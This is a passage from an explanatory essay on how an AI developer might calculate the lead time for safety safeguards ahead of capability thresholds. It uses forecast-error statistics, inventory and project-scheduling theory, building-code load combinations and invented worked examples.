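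The remaining goals leave little lead time. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It aims to have automated investigations of attacks and close monitoring of its internal AI development by 1 January 2027, and a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. If its models reach that level in early 2027 and the safeguards are on schedule, the first two will be ready only weeks before the models are, and the security improvements will come months after. Early 2027 is the early end of Anthropic's range, so the lead time to a median date would be longer.

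### From a nine-month plan to 12 months

Suppose the hypothetical developer's engineers expect to build their safeguard in nine months. The developer has finished six similar projects, and multiplies the nine months by each project's ratio of actual to planned time. All the numbers are invented.

| Past project | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Actual / planned | Nine-month plan at that ratio (months) |
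|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 0.89 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 1.11 | 10 |
| D | 9 | 13 | 1.44 | 13 |
| E | 18 | 28 | 1.56 | 14 |
| F | 6 | 12 | 2.00 | 18 |
| Average | | | 1.33 | 12 |

The past projects took a third longer than planned on average, which turns nine months into 12. The squared differences from 12 add up to 70, so the residual error follows from the method used earlier for the forecasts:

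√(70 / 5) × √(1 + 1/6) = 4.0 months

NASA's missions offer a rough comparison. They overran by 28% on average, and at that rate a project planned for nine months would take 11.5. The spread in their overruns would give a residual error of about 2.6 months. The developer's larger figure is plausible for a company with few past projects and some research still to do.

The 12 months already include the usual overrun, so the developer should not add another third for lateness. If it had relied on the nine-month plan and planned to finish by the forecast arrival date in month 24, it would have started in month 15. With an average overrun, the safeguard would then be ready in month 27, three months late.

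## How is a lead time calculated from the two errors?

To calculate a lead time, a developer chooses how likely it wants to be to finish on time, then works out how early it must plan to finish to reach that probability. With the invented errors of 8 months for the arrival date and 4 months for the build time, a 95% chance requires a lead time of 14.7 months. The forecast arrival date is 24 months away and the safeguard takes 12 months to build, so even if the developer starts today, its lead time is only 12 months and its chance of finishing on time is about 91%.

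### The lead-time formula

Two things can use up a lead time: the build can overrun, and the model can cross the threshold early. If the build runs 5 months over and the model arrives 7 months early, a lead time of 12 months is just gone. The safeguard is on time when

lead time > build overrun + months of early arrival

A build that finishes early or a model that arrives late counts as a negative number. The right-hand side is the combined error, which averages zero because the developer has already corrected both estimates for bias. If the two errors are independent, so that an overrun is no more likely when the model comes early, their variances add. The combined error then has a standard deviation of √(σ_A² + σ_B²), where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the residual errors in the arrival date and the build time.

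The developer now needs the matching quantile, the value that the combined error stays below with the chosen probability. If both errors follow a bell curve, the quantile lies z standard deviations above zero, and statistical tables give z. The lead time L is therefore

L = z√(σ_A² + σ_B²)

For the invented developer, √(8² + 4²) is 8.9 months. At 95%, z is 1.645, which gives 14.7 months. (With lopsided errors the rule still holds, but the quantile has to come from their actual distribution.)

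| On-time probability | z | Lead time (months) | Ready date (months from now) | Start date (months from now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 ago |
| 99% | 2.33 | 20.8 | 3.2 | 8.8 ago |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 27.6 | 3.6 ago | 15.6 ago |

To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, the developer should have started work 2.7 months ago. Starting today leaves a lead time of 12 months, or 1.34 standard deviations, which gives a 91% chance on a bell curve. The developer could still reach 95% by cutting the build to 9.3 months, or by improving its forecasts enough to reduce the arrival error from 8 months to about 6. Making the build perfectly predictable would not be enough, because the arrival error alone requires a lead time of 13.2 months.

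The multiplier z corresponds to the reliability index β in building codes. Setting z to 3.0, the β that American engineers chose for steel members, would give a lead time of 26.8 months, which is longer than the forecast.

### Safety lead time in factories

Manufacturers have a simpler version of this problem. In material requirements planning (MRP), a factory works backwards from the date a product is due to the date it must order each part. Deliveries can be late, so planners order earlier by a "safety lead time", which corresponds to a safeguard's lead time. The "planned lead time" in MRP also includes the expected delivery time, so for the invented developer it would be 12 + 14.7 = 26.7 months.

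Ould-Louly and Dolgui (2002), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for the MPS Parameterization Under Uncertainty*, cite a rule from 1981 that has the same form as the formula above:

planned lead time = mean lead time + k × standard deviation

*Extensions to the Guaranteed Service Model for Industrial Applications* (2023) uses a version from the researcher Inderfurth, in which k depends on the chosen probability that the delivery arrives within the planned time. This rule covers only the delivery, because the factory treats the due date as fixed. A developer that copied it would set aside 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 months for error in the build time and nothing for error in the arrival date. It would believe it had a 95% chance of being on time, but the actual chance would be 77%.

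*Parameterization of MRP for Supply Planning Under Lead Time Uncertainties*, by Dolgui, Hnaien and colleagues, describes a cruder practice in which companies multiply each supplier's contractual delivery time by a reliability coefficient of 1 or more, based on past experience. Dolgui and colleagues object that the choice of coefficient is subjective and may not minimise costs.

This coefficient is the closest equivalent in production planning to the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft, but it works poorly for safeguards. Multiplying the hypothetical 12-month build time by 1.5 gives 18 months, which leaves a lead time of 6 months and a 75% chance of being on time. The lead time also grows with the length of the work instead of with the errors. A classifier that takes one month to build would get half a month of lead time, even if the date the developer needs it were uncertain by 8 months.

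Simulations support the idea that ordering earlier improves punctuality. *How Periodic Forecast Updates Influence MRP Planning Parameters* (2024) reports a finding by Enns that longer planned lead times can raise the service level (roughly the share of demand that a factory meets on time), whether or not forecasts are biased. They also lead to excess stock, as Molinder found in 1997. Researchers disagree about whether factories should hold spare time or spare parts, and the results are inconclusive even where the timing of demand is the main uncertainty, as it is for a developer. A developer has no real equivalent of spare parts, and the closest is an interim measure that it can switch on at once, such as restricting a model to vetted users.

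### Several safeguards at once

A capability threshold may require several safeguards, as ASL-3 required both classifiers and security controls. Ould-Louly and Dolgui study the same situation in manufacturing, where one missing part stops assembly. To reach a 95% service level with three independent parts, they require each part to be available with probability 0.95^(1/3), or 98.3%.

That is slightly too strict for safeguards, because they all share one arrival date, and every team gets more time if the model comes late. Suppose the developer needs three safeguards, each with an independent build error of 4 months. A lead time of 14.7 months gives about a 91% chance that all three are ready, and a 95% chance requires about 17.4 months.

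### Where the target probability comes from

The formula does not determine whether the developer should aim for 80% or 99%, but the newsvendor model from inventory theory offers a way to choose. In this model, a newspaper seller orders papers each morning without knowing the demand. If a paper costs $1 and sells for $4, each paper short loses the seller $3 of profit and each unsold paper wastes $1. The seller should order enough to meet demand on 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of mornings. Reveliotis proves in *Optimal order sizing for the newsvendor model with discrete demand* that the best order is the smallest one whose chance of meeting demand is at least this ratio.

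According to Dolgui and colleagues, Weeks showed in 1981 that setting a lead time is the same problem when finishing early and finishing late each have a cost. Let C_early be the cost of each month that the safeguard is ready before the developer needs it, and C_late the cost of each month that it is late. Suppose the developer considers adding a little more lead time, and p is its on-time probability. With probability p the safeguard would have been on time anyway, so the extra time costs C_early per month. With probability 1 − p it would have been late, and the extra time saves C_late per month. The developer should keep adding time until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

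p × C_early = (1 − p) × C_late

Solving for p gives the target:

p = C_late / (C_late + C_early)

If being a month late is 19 times as bad as being a month early, the target is 19/20, or 95%. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives 90%, and 99 to 1 gives 99%. By Reveliotis's result, a developer that plans in whole months should round up, so 14.7 months becomes 15.

An outsider can also run the calculation backwards to see how a developer's plan weighs being late against being early. The hypothetical developer's 91% is the right target only if being a month late is about ten times as bad as being a month early. A developer that aims for the forecast date is acting as if the two were equally bad, which would be hard to defend for a safeguard against biological weapons.

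The cost of being early includes the computing power for classifiers that are not yet necessary and the legitimate requests they block. Other costs arise whenever work starts sooner, whether or not the model turns out to be early, because the engineers are unavailable for other work. *Due Date Assignment for Production Systems* (Seidmann and Smith, 1981) includes a cost of this kind that rises with the length of the lead time, in addition to the costs of earliness and lateness. If this cost were also 1 per month in the invented example, the target would fall to (19 − 1) / (19 + 1), or 90%, and the lead time to 11.5 months.

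Developers can save money by planning a separate lead time for each stage of the build. *Optimal Leadtimes Planning in a Serial Production System* describes the standard procedure as taking a percentile of the total processing time and passing the order from stage to stage without a pause. That can be wasteful when unfinished work becomes more expensive to hold at each stage, so the paper instead sets a planned lead time for every stage. Yano (1987), in *Setting Planned Leadtimes in Serial Production Systems with Tardiness Costs*, gives a procedure for two-stage lines. Similarly, a developer could finish a cheap prototype early and plan a wait before hiring the reviewers who will run the system.

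*Optimal feeding buffers for projects or batch supply chains* (2007) extends the newsvendor result to whole projects, including those whose tasks tend to run late together. In the best plan, the cost of starting a task earlier matches the task's criticality, roughly the chance that it will delay the project. Tasks that cost little to start early should therefore start very early. Booking outside testers costs little, so it should almost never be the reason a safeguard is late.

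### When lateness does irreversible harm

The newsvendor formula assumes that costs add up month by month and that gains and losses average out over many decisions. These assumptions fit a newspaper seller, who can order more on Tuesday after running out on Monday, better than a developer, who cannot get a stolen model back and may face a given threshold only once.

The harm may also have little to do with how late the safeguard is. A thief needs one successful copy, so most of the damage could come in the first month. Suppose that being late at all does a fixed amount of harm K, however long the delay. With bell-curve errors, the best lead time then satisfies

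K × φ(z) / σ = C_early × p

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and σ is the combined error of 8.9 months. The left side is the harm that a little more lead time prevents, and the right side is what it costs. If K equals the cost of being 82 months early, the answer is again 95% and 14.7 months. If K equals 1,000 months, the target is 99.7% and the lead time 24.7 months.

Neither formula helps if nobody can quantify the harm from lateness. As that harm grows without limit, the target approaches 100%, and the lead time also grows without limit because a bell curve has no upper end. The developer then has to set the target another way. Ould-Louly and Dolgui fix the service level first and minimise the remaining costs, which avoids putting a price on shortages.

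Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose something similar for AI. They recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable, as a likelihood and severity of harm, and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. The same limit could give an on-time probability:

allowed chance of being late = acceptable risk / chance of catastrophe if late

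Suppose society accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a late safeguard leads to a catastrophe in 1 case out of 100. The safeguard may then be late 1% of the time, which requires a lead time of 20.8 months. If society accepts a risk of only 1 in a million, the safeguard may be late once in 10,000 cases, and the lead time rises to about 33 months. Britain's nuclear regulator uses the same two figures for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. It treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For risks between two such limits, many industries require further reductions until the cost of reducing the risk more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

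These limits concern a different kind of harm, so they only indicate the scale. The 1% chance of catastrophe is also a guess, and if it were 10%, the 20.8 months would become 27.6. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions alone, and the same caution applies to a lead time derived from such estimates. Very high targets also depend on the far end of the bell curve, about which six past forecasts provide almost no evidence.

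The newsvendor formula can be used again if a developer can reliably keep a model unreleased until its misuse filter works. A late filter then leads to lost revenue instead of deaths, and lost revenue adds up month by month. Delaying release doesn't make the formula usable for protection against theft.

### Who bears each cost

The developer bears most of the costs of having the safeguard early, but the public would suffer most of the harm if it were late. Suppose that only 3 of the 19 units of harm per month fall on the developer, as fines and lost customers. If the developer counts only its own costs, its target is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, and its lead time is 6 months instead of 14.7. It could wait another six months before starting work and still consider its plan optimal.

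Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and that companies should decide if regulators don't. Deciding in advance makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable, though it may still be tempted to produce a low risk estimate. Similarly, a company using the newsvendor formula could justify a shorter lead time by choosing a low value for C_late.

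A regulator would also have to count the burden that early safeguards place on users, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions a classifier blocks. Koessler and colleagues note that some benefits of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances, may not appear in a company's revenue. Counting these losses raises C_early and lowers the target. Koessler and colleagues still favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

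### Lead times from six past forecasts

The calculation so far treats the arrival error of 8 months as exact, but the developer estimated it from six past forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a classical formula for forecast intervals leaves out this kind of uncertainty. Leaving it out has a large effect when the sample is small. The table gives the lead time for the arrival error alone, without the build time.

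| Method | Calculation | Lead time (months) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error known exactly | 1.645 × 8.0 | 13.2 | How much covers 95% of arrivals if the standard deviation really is 8 months? |
| Prediction interval | 2.015 × 8.0 | 16.1 | How much gives a 95% chance of covering the next arrival, given only six past errors? |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | 3.707 × 7.4 | 27.4 | How much covers at least 95% of all future arrivals, with 95% confidence? |

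The 2.015 comes from Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than a bell curve to allow for an estimated standard deviation. The 8.0 already includes the uncertainty in the bias. The 3.707 is the factor for six samples in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*, the same kind of factor that engineers use for material strengths. It already allows for an uncertain average, so the developer multiplies it by the raw scatter of 7.4 months.

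The 95% in the prediction interval is an average across possible samples. If many developers each scored six forecasts and calculated their lead times this way, 95% of the lead times would cover the next arrival. But some developers would happen to draw six unusually similar errors and set their lead times too short. For about three developers in ten, the lead time would cover less than 95% of future arrivals. With the tolerance limit, this would happen to only one developer in 20.

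The prediction interval is the right choice for a single decision about the next threshold, because the developer wants to know its chance of being on time for that threshold. Materials engineers use tolerance limits because they will build thousands of parts to one strength value, and an unlucky test sample could set that value too high for all of them. Tolerance limits would similarly suit a regulator that fixed one lead time for many future thresholds, or a developer that had to demonstrate, and not merely expect, a 95% on-time rate.

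The invented developer cannot meet the tolerance limit, because its safeguard would have needed to be ready more than three months ago. If it uses the prediction method and also allows for a build error estimated from six projects, its total lead time rises from 14.7 months to about 17, using a standard approximation.

More data would shorten both answers. The next table keeps the scatter at 7.4 months and changes only the number of past forecasts.

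| Past forecasts | Prediction interval (months) | 95/95 tolerance limit (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 16.1 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 21.5 |
| 20 | 13.1 | 17.7 |

With the prediction method, going from three forecasts to six shortens the lead time by almost nine months, while going from 10 to 20 shortens it by about one month. These figures assume independent errors.

A developer with few forecasts of its own could borrow other people's. Farmer and Lafond had cost records for 53 technologies, many with only 15 or 20 data points, which is too few to test a forecasting method on one technology. They assumed that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own rate of progress and volatility. They then made forecasts as if from past dates and pooled the errors. AI developers could pool scored forecasts in the same way, but only for thresholds more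 alike than the virology test and the laboratory trial with novices.

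## Should separate buffers be added or pooled?

A developer should normally pool its buffers, because a very early model and a very late safeguard are unlikely to coincide by chance. It should move towards adding them if a single cause could produce both errors. In the invented example, pooling gives a lead time of 14.7 months and adding gives 19.7 months.

### The two rules

Adding the buffers means allowing for each source of error in full. For a 95% probability of being on time, the hypothetical developer would set aside 1.645 × 8 = 13.16 months for the arrival date and 1.645 × 4 = 6.58 months for the build, or 19.7 months in total.

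Pooling squares each buffer, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(13.16² + 6.58²) = 14.7 months

Engineers call this way of pooling buffers root-sum-square. It gives the same answer as the basic lead-time formula, which assumes the arrival and build errors are independent. With pooling, the build error adds only about 1.5 months to the 13.2 months required for the arrival error alone.

If the errors are linked, the formula needs another term:

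L = z√(σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

ρ is the correlation between early arrival and late completion. It is positive if builds tend to overrun when models come early, and negative if they tend to finish sooner. The last column of the table shows the developer's probability of finishing on time if it starts today, which leaves a lead time of 12 months.

| Correlation ρ | Combined error (months) | Lead time for 95% (months) | On-time probability if work starts today |
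|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 93% |
| 0 | 8.9 | 14.7 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 16.1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 17.4 | 87% |
| 1 | 12.0 | 19.7 | 84% |

At ρ = 1 the expression under the root becomes (σ_A + σ_B)², so the formula gives the same 19.7 months as adding. Adding the buffers therefore assumes that the errors are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, 19.7 months gives an on-time probability of 98.6%, above the developer's 95% target. If the developer pools the buffers and ρ is 0.5, 14.7 months gives 92%.

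### Tolerance stacking in manufacturing

Manufacturers make the same choice when they assemble parts. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its intended size. If four parts are laid end to end and each may be off by 1 millimetre, the whole stack could be off by 4 millimetres. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, calls this sum the arithmetic or worst-case tolerance. Every assembly that allows for it will fit, provided that inspectors reject every part outside its limits. But the worst case rarely happens unless someone deliberately picks parts to produce it, and planning for it forces manufacturers to make each part very precisely.

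The statistical method pools the tolerances, which gives √4 = 2 millimetres for the four parts. If the sizes follow bell curves and each tolerance equals three standard deviations, about 27 assemblies in 10,000 will fall outside that range. *Worst-Case Tolerance Analysis*, a guide from the software company PTC, notes that worst-case limits are often required for critical interfaces, while the statistical method can reduce costs elsewhere.

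Adding the buffers does not give a developer the same certainty, because errors in dates have no hard limits. An inspector can throw away a part that is too long, but nobody can reject a model that arrives 20 months early. Even a buffer of 19.7 months therefore leaves some chance of being late.

Scholz regards independence as probably the most essential assumption of the statistical method. The assumption can fail when several parts come from the same machine or when heat expands all of them at once. Manufacturers also found that more assemblies failed than the method predicted, so some multiplied the pooled tolerance by an inflation factor. One engineer proposed a factor of 1.5 in 1962, because production staff usually stated only two-thirds of the true spread when asked what tolerance they could hold. A developer that takes its errors from scored forecasts and finished projects needs such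 a factor less than one that asks its engineers for a range.

Another remedy separates errors that persist from those that vary. A worn tool may make every part slightly too long, and such shifts do not cancel out from one assembly to the next. Some engineers therefore add the possible shifts in full and pool only the remaining scatter. If up to a fifth of each tolerance could be a persistent shift, the four parts need

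0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 millimetres

This hybrid suits lead times well. If the developer switches to a new supplier that it expects to be two months slower than its previous ones, it should add those two months in full to the pooled 14.7, for a total of 16.7 months. It should not add the bias in its past forecasts, because the forecast date already allows for that.

### The project buffer of critical chain scheduling

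Critical chain scheduling, which Eliyahu Goldratt popularised in a 1997 business novel, pools the safety margins within a project. Goldratt thought people pad the estimate for each task and then waste the padding. He proposed giving each task a duration it has a 50% chance of meeting, and moving the padding into one project buffer at the end. The buffer protects the critical chain, the sequence of tasks that determines how long the project takes.

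*On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* (Herroelen and Leus, 2000) describes two ways to size the buffer. The simple rule sets it to half the length of the chain, so a two-year project gets an extra year. The other takes the difference between each task's safe and unpadded estimates and pools those differences by root-sum-square. Herroelen and Leus compared the rules in simulations of 110 standard test problems with 7 to 50 tasks each. The half-length rule could make the buffer much too large, and the advantage of root-sum-square grew with project size.

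The simulations favoured pooling partly because they drew each task's duration independently, which left out any cause that slows the whole project. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, make such causes central to their method by multiplying all the task times in a project by a common factor that varies between projects. Trietsch (2010), in *Optimal Crashing and Buffering of Stochastic Serial Projects*, explains that tasks may share errors because, for example, one person estimated them all, or because bad weather or the state of the economy affects many of them.

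Suppose the invented 12-month build consists of 12 tasks that take a month each on average, with independent errors of half a month. Pooling gives a total error of √12 × 0.5 = 1.7 months. If a common factor also makes the whole project faster or slower, with a standard deviation of 30%, or 3.6 months, the total error rises to about 4 months. Dividing the same work into 120 tasks, with proportionally smaller errors, would cut the independent part to about half a month, but no amount of division would reduce the common factor's contribution.

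Real projects support this objection. Trietsch and Baker examined five projects from one organisation and predicted each project's total task time, assuming the tasks were independent. In three of the five, the actual total fell in the top or bottom 1% of the predicted range. In another group of nine projects, deadlines set to give a 90% chance of success would have been missed in eight, though mainly because the estimates were too optimistic.

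They also argue that critical chain scheduling would have failed in all the cases they studied, because it halves the original estimates, and the estimates were not padded on average in any of those cases. *Critical Chain Project Scheduling* (Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester, 2001) cites reports that the method succeeded at Lucent Technologies and Harris Semiconductor and failed elsewhere.

One merit of the half-length rule is that its buffer grows in proportion to the project's length. According to *The effect of systemic errors on optimal project buffers* (2005), shared estimation errors require a buffer of at least some fraction of the estimated duration when the target probability is high. The right fraction depends on past data, so there is no reason for it to be one half. The hypothetical developer mostly avoids underestimating shared errors because it measured its 4-month build error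 on whole projects. A developer that pooled the errors of individual tasks could easily get a figure less than half as large.

### Load combinations in building codes

A building may have to withstand a crowd, a storm and heavy snow, but probably not the worst of each at once. Structural engineers usually apply Turkstra's rule, combining the extreme value of one variable load with the values they would expect of the others at that time. They repeat the calculation for each variable load and design for the worst result. The dead load counts in full because it is always there. Structure magazine (2014) quotes a commentary on the American loading standard that describes the same scheme.

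Canada's building code shows how much the choice of rule matters. *Loads and Load Combinations for NBCC* (Bartlett, 2004) lists the load combinations in the 1995 code and those that replaced them. The table applies both sets to a hypothetical column with dead, live and wind loads of 100 kilonewtons each.

| Rule | Calculation | Design load (kilonewtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Add every load with its full factor | 1.25 × 100 + 1.5 × 100 + 1.4 × 100 | 415 |
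| 1995 code: one discount for both variable loads | 1.25 × 100 + 0.7 × (1.5 × 100 + 1.5 × 100) | 335 |
| New code: live load at its extreme | 1.25 × 100 + 1.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 | 315 |
| New code: wind at its extreme | 1.25 × 100 + 1.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 | 315 |

The change went in the direction Turkstra (1980) had recommended after finding such combinations preferable to a general discount. One advantage is that engineers can adjust them for unusual structures. Bartlett asks designers to imagine structures where simultaneous peaks would be unlikely and others where they would be expected.

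A developer should ask the same question about its errors, but it should not use the codes' discounts. Loads vary over decades, so two brief peaks can easily fall at different times. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007) explains that when one load on a bridge is extreme, the others are often near their averages. A threshold and a build each produce only one error, and both errors count whenever they occur. If the developer still set the build error to its average, which is zero after correction for bias, it would plan for the arrival error alone. Its lead time would be 13.2 months and its on-time probability 93%, slightly below its 95% target. Root-sum-square accounts for the build error properly and adds another month and a half.

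### Which AI errors are linked

A sudden jump in AI capability can cause both errors at once, because it brings the threshold forward and may also make the planned safeguard inadequate. Engineers might design a classifier to withstand skilled human attackers, then have to rebuild it because models have become better at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's automated jailbreak search is an early sign of this. The jump could also make a model more attractive to state hackers, so the developer would need stronger security than planned.

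Faster progress can also shorten the build, especially for safeguards that consist mostly of software. This lowers the correlation and could make it negative.

The developer can turn these arguments into a correlation by estimating how many extra months of work come with each month of early arrival:

ρ = extra build months per month of early arrival × σ_A / σ_B

Suppose a model that arrives eight months early requires two months of rework on the safeguard. Each month of early arrival then adds a quarter of a month of rework, and the correlation ρ is 0.25 × 8 / 4 = 0.5. If AI assistance saves one of those two months, ρ falls to 0.25 and the 95% lead time falls from 17.4 months to 16.1. If it saves three months, ρ becomes −0.25 and the lead time is 13.2 months.

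Past data will seldom show how strongly arrival and build errors are correlated. Even if the developer had six pairs of these errors and found no correlation, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.8 to +0.8. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on judgement about causes. For a misuse classifier, the two effects may roughly cancel, so simple pooling is a reasonable starting point. For protection against theft by states, where AI can do less to speed up the work, a correlation of 0.5 seems more prudent and would add 2.7 months to the lead time.

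### Safeguards that must all be ready

When a threshold requires several safeguards at once, as ASL-3 did, the developer is late if any one of them is late.

Even when every team is as likely to finish early as late, the last team to finish tends to be late. If two independent builds each take 12 months on average, with an error of 4 months, the slower one takes 14.3 months on average. Project planners call this merge bias, and *Uncertainty in Task Duration and Cost Estimates* lists it among the known problems of PERT, a widely used scheduling method.

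Other safeguards can substitute for one another. If a misuse filter is late, the developer may be able to restrict the model to a small group of vetted users instead, so only one of the two measures has to be ready at launch. The next table compares the cases for two safeguards, using the invented build time and errors. The builds are independent of each other and of the arrival date.

| What the threshold requires | On-time probability if both builds start today | Lead time for 95% (months) |
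|---|---|---|
| One safeguard, with no alternative | 91% | 14.7 |
| Two safeguards, both necessary | 87% | 16.5 |
| Two safeguards, either sufficient | 95% | 12.0 |

With a substitute, the hypothetical developer could reach its 95% target by starting today, which it cannot do with a single safeguard. Each safeguard has a 9% chance of being late, and there is a 5% chance that both will be. Multiplying 9% by 9% would give less than 1%, but the two delays are not independent, because a model that arrives very early would make both safeguards late.

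Shared staff and suppliers also link the two builds. If the build errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one safeguard is ready falls from 95% to 94%. The chance that both are ready rises from 87% to 88%, because delays tend to happen together. This gain assumes that sharing does not lengthen either build, but it usually does when staff are scarce. If one team must build the safeguards one after the other, it will plan to finish the second in month 24, the forecast arrival date. The chance that both are ready on time then cannot exceed 50%.

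*An investigation of buffer sizing techniques in critical chain scheduling* accounts for this kind of scarcity by proposing a buffer that depends partly on how tight a project's resources are. A developer can also reduce the problem by giving substitute safeguards to different teams. Vetting depends on reviewers and customers' paperwork, while a classifier depends on engineers and computing power, so a shortage that delays one need not delay the other. But vetting is a substitute only if it would keep the model safe without the classifier. If the developer needs both to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it should plan for the 87%.

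## What happens when errors are lopsided or extreme?

The lead-time formula assumes errors follow a bell curve, so early and late errors are equally common and very large ones are rare. Critics warn that such symmetric margins are too small, but for build times this is true only at high target probabilities. For arrival dates, the margin can be too small or too large, because only an early arrival is dangerous.

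Errors can depart from a bell curve in two ways. A skewed distribution stretches further on one side than the other. A heavy-tailed distribution produces more extreme errors than a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

### Long overruns

Build times are probably skewed, because a 12-month project cannot finish more than 12 months early but can finish two years late. Planners often model such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the build time follows a bell curve. A project is then as likely to take more than twice its median time as less than half of it.

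Suppose a riskier build than the one in the running example has a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean and standard deviation are

mean = 12 × exp(0.5² / 2) = 13.6 months

standard deviation = 13.6 × √(exp(0.5²) − 1) = 7.25 months

The 95th percentile of the build time is 12 × exp(1.645 × 0.5), or 27.3 months. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 13.6 + 1.645 × 7.25, or 25.5 months.

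| Chance of finishing within this time | Lognormal (months) | Bell curve (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 90% | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| 95% | 27.3 | 25.5 |
| 99% | 38.4 | 30.5 |
| 99.9% | 56.3 | 36.0 |

The lead time calculated from a bell curve is too short only above about the 90th percentile. It falls short by less than two months at 95% and by almost eight at 99%. At 80% it is more than a month too long, because the few very long overruns raise the standard deviation without affecting most projects.

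In the running example, skew in the build time hardly matters because the arrival error is twice as large and dominates the total. If the 12-month build time, with its 4-month error, is lognormal, the lead time for a 95% chance of being on time rises from 14.7 months to about 14.9, and the lead time for 99% rises by less than a month. Skew would matter more for a safeguard whose build time is less certain than the arrival date, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

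### Late tails and early jumps

An arrival date can have a long late tail for the same reason a build time can. A threshold that forecasters expect in 24 months may turn out to be ten years away. But if tests show that no model has crossed it yet, it cannot arrive more than 24 months early. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 months has no such limit, so it implies a chance of about 1 in 740 that a model has already crossed the threshold.

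Suppose the arrival time is lognormal, with the usual median of 24 months and standard deviation of 8. The log standard deviation is then 0.31, and the 5th percentile is

24 × exp(−1.645 × 0.31) = 14.4 months

A buffer of 9.6 months therefore covers 95% of arrivals, compared with 13.2 months under the bell curve. With build error included, the lead time is about 11.7 months instead of 14.7, so the developer could reach its 95% target by starting today. The formula makes the lead time too long here because most of the standard deviation comes from late arrivals, which do no harm.

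A late tail also affects the correction for bias. The mean of this distribution is 25.2 months, so a forecaster who subtracts the average past error will set the date more than a month after the median. About 56% of arrivals will come before that date. Subtracting the median error avoids this. The developer's six past forecasts have a mean and median error of −4 months, so both corrections give the same date.

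Sudden advances have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new training method brings the threshold forward by 16 months, and that the remaining error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.4 months. The overall standard deviation is again 8:

√(6.4² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 16²) = 8.0 months

With the median still at 24 months and the build error included, a 95% chance now requires a lead time of 16.8 months, and a 99% chance requires 24.9 instead of 20.8. The next table leaves out the build error to show the effect of the shape alone. Its last row uses a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for heavy tails on both sides.

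| Shape of the arrival error (standard deviation 8 months) | Buffer for 95% (months) | Buffer for 99% (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 13.2 | 18.6 |
| Long late tail | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| 10% chance of a 16-month jump | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Heavy tails on both sides | 10.9 | 21.0 |

Heavy tails on both sides lower the 95% buffer and raise the 99% buffer, compared with a bell curve of the same standard deviation. A few extreme errors account for much of the standard deviation, so ordinary errors must be smaller. With this distribution, the symmetric margin is too small only for targets above about 98%.

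These comparisons assume that the developer knows the standard deviation, including the effect of any jumps. If each forecast has a 10% chance of such a jump, there is a 53% chance that six forecasts will contain none (0.9⁶). A developer whose six forecasts contained no jumps would measure an error of about 6.4 months and plan a lead time of 17.6 months for a 99% chance of being on time. Its actual chance would be about 95%, so it would be late about five times as often as it intended.

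### Jumps in other technologies

The largest test of forecast errors found little sign of heavy tails. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 backdated cost forecasts for 53 technologies, and the errors were larger than their simplest model predicted. They simulated heavy-tailed shocks to see whether these could explain the gap, but the shocks mostly increased errors at short forecast horizons, while the real errors were also too large at long ones. A better explanation was that cost changes tend to persist, so one good year often follows another. Some technologies changed trend abruptly, but these breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

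This is only moderately reassuring about AI. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and many of the yearly figures are averages, which can hide a sudden change. The forecasts are also of costs, whereas a capability threshold depends on performance.

Performance seems to improve less smoothly than traditional forecasting curves assume. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied 25 technologies using a combined 804 years of performance data. In their Step And Wait model, a technology improves in irregular steps with pauses between them. The model predicted progress better than traditional smooth curves, including the exponential growth of Moore's law. Technologies with long average pauses also tended to take large steps. If AI behaves the same way, a developer should not treat a year of little progress as evidence that the threshold has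 moved further away.

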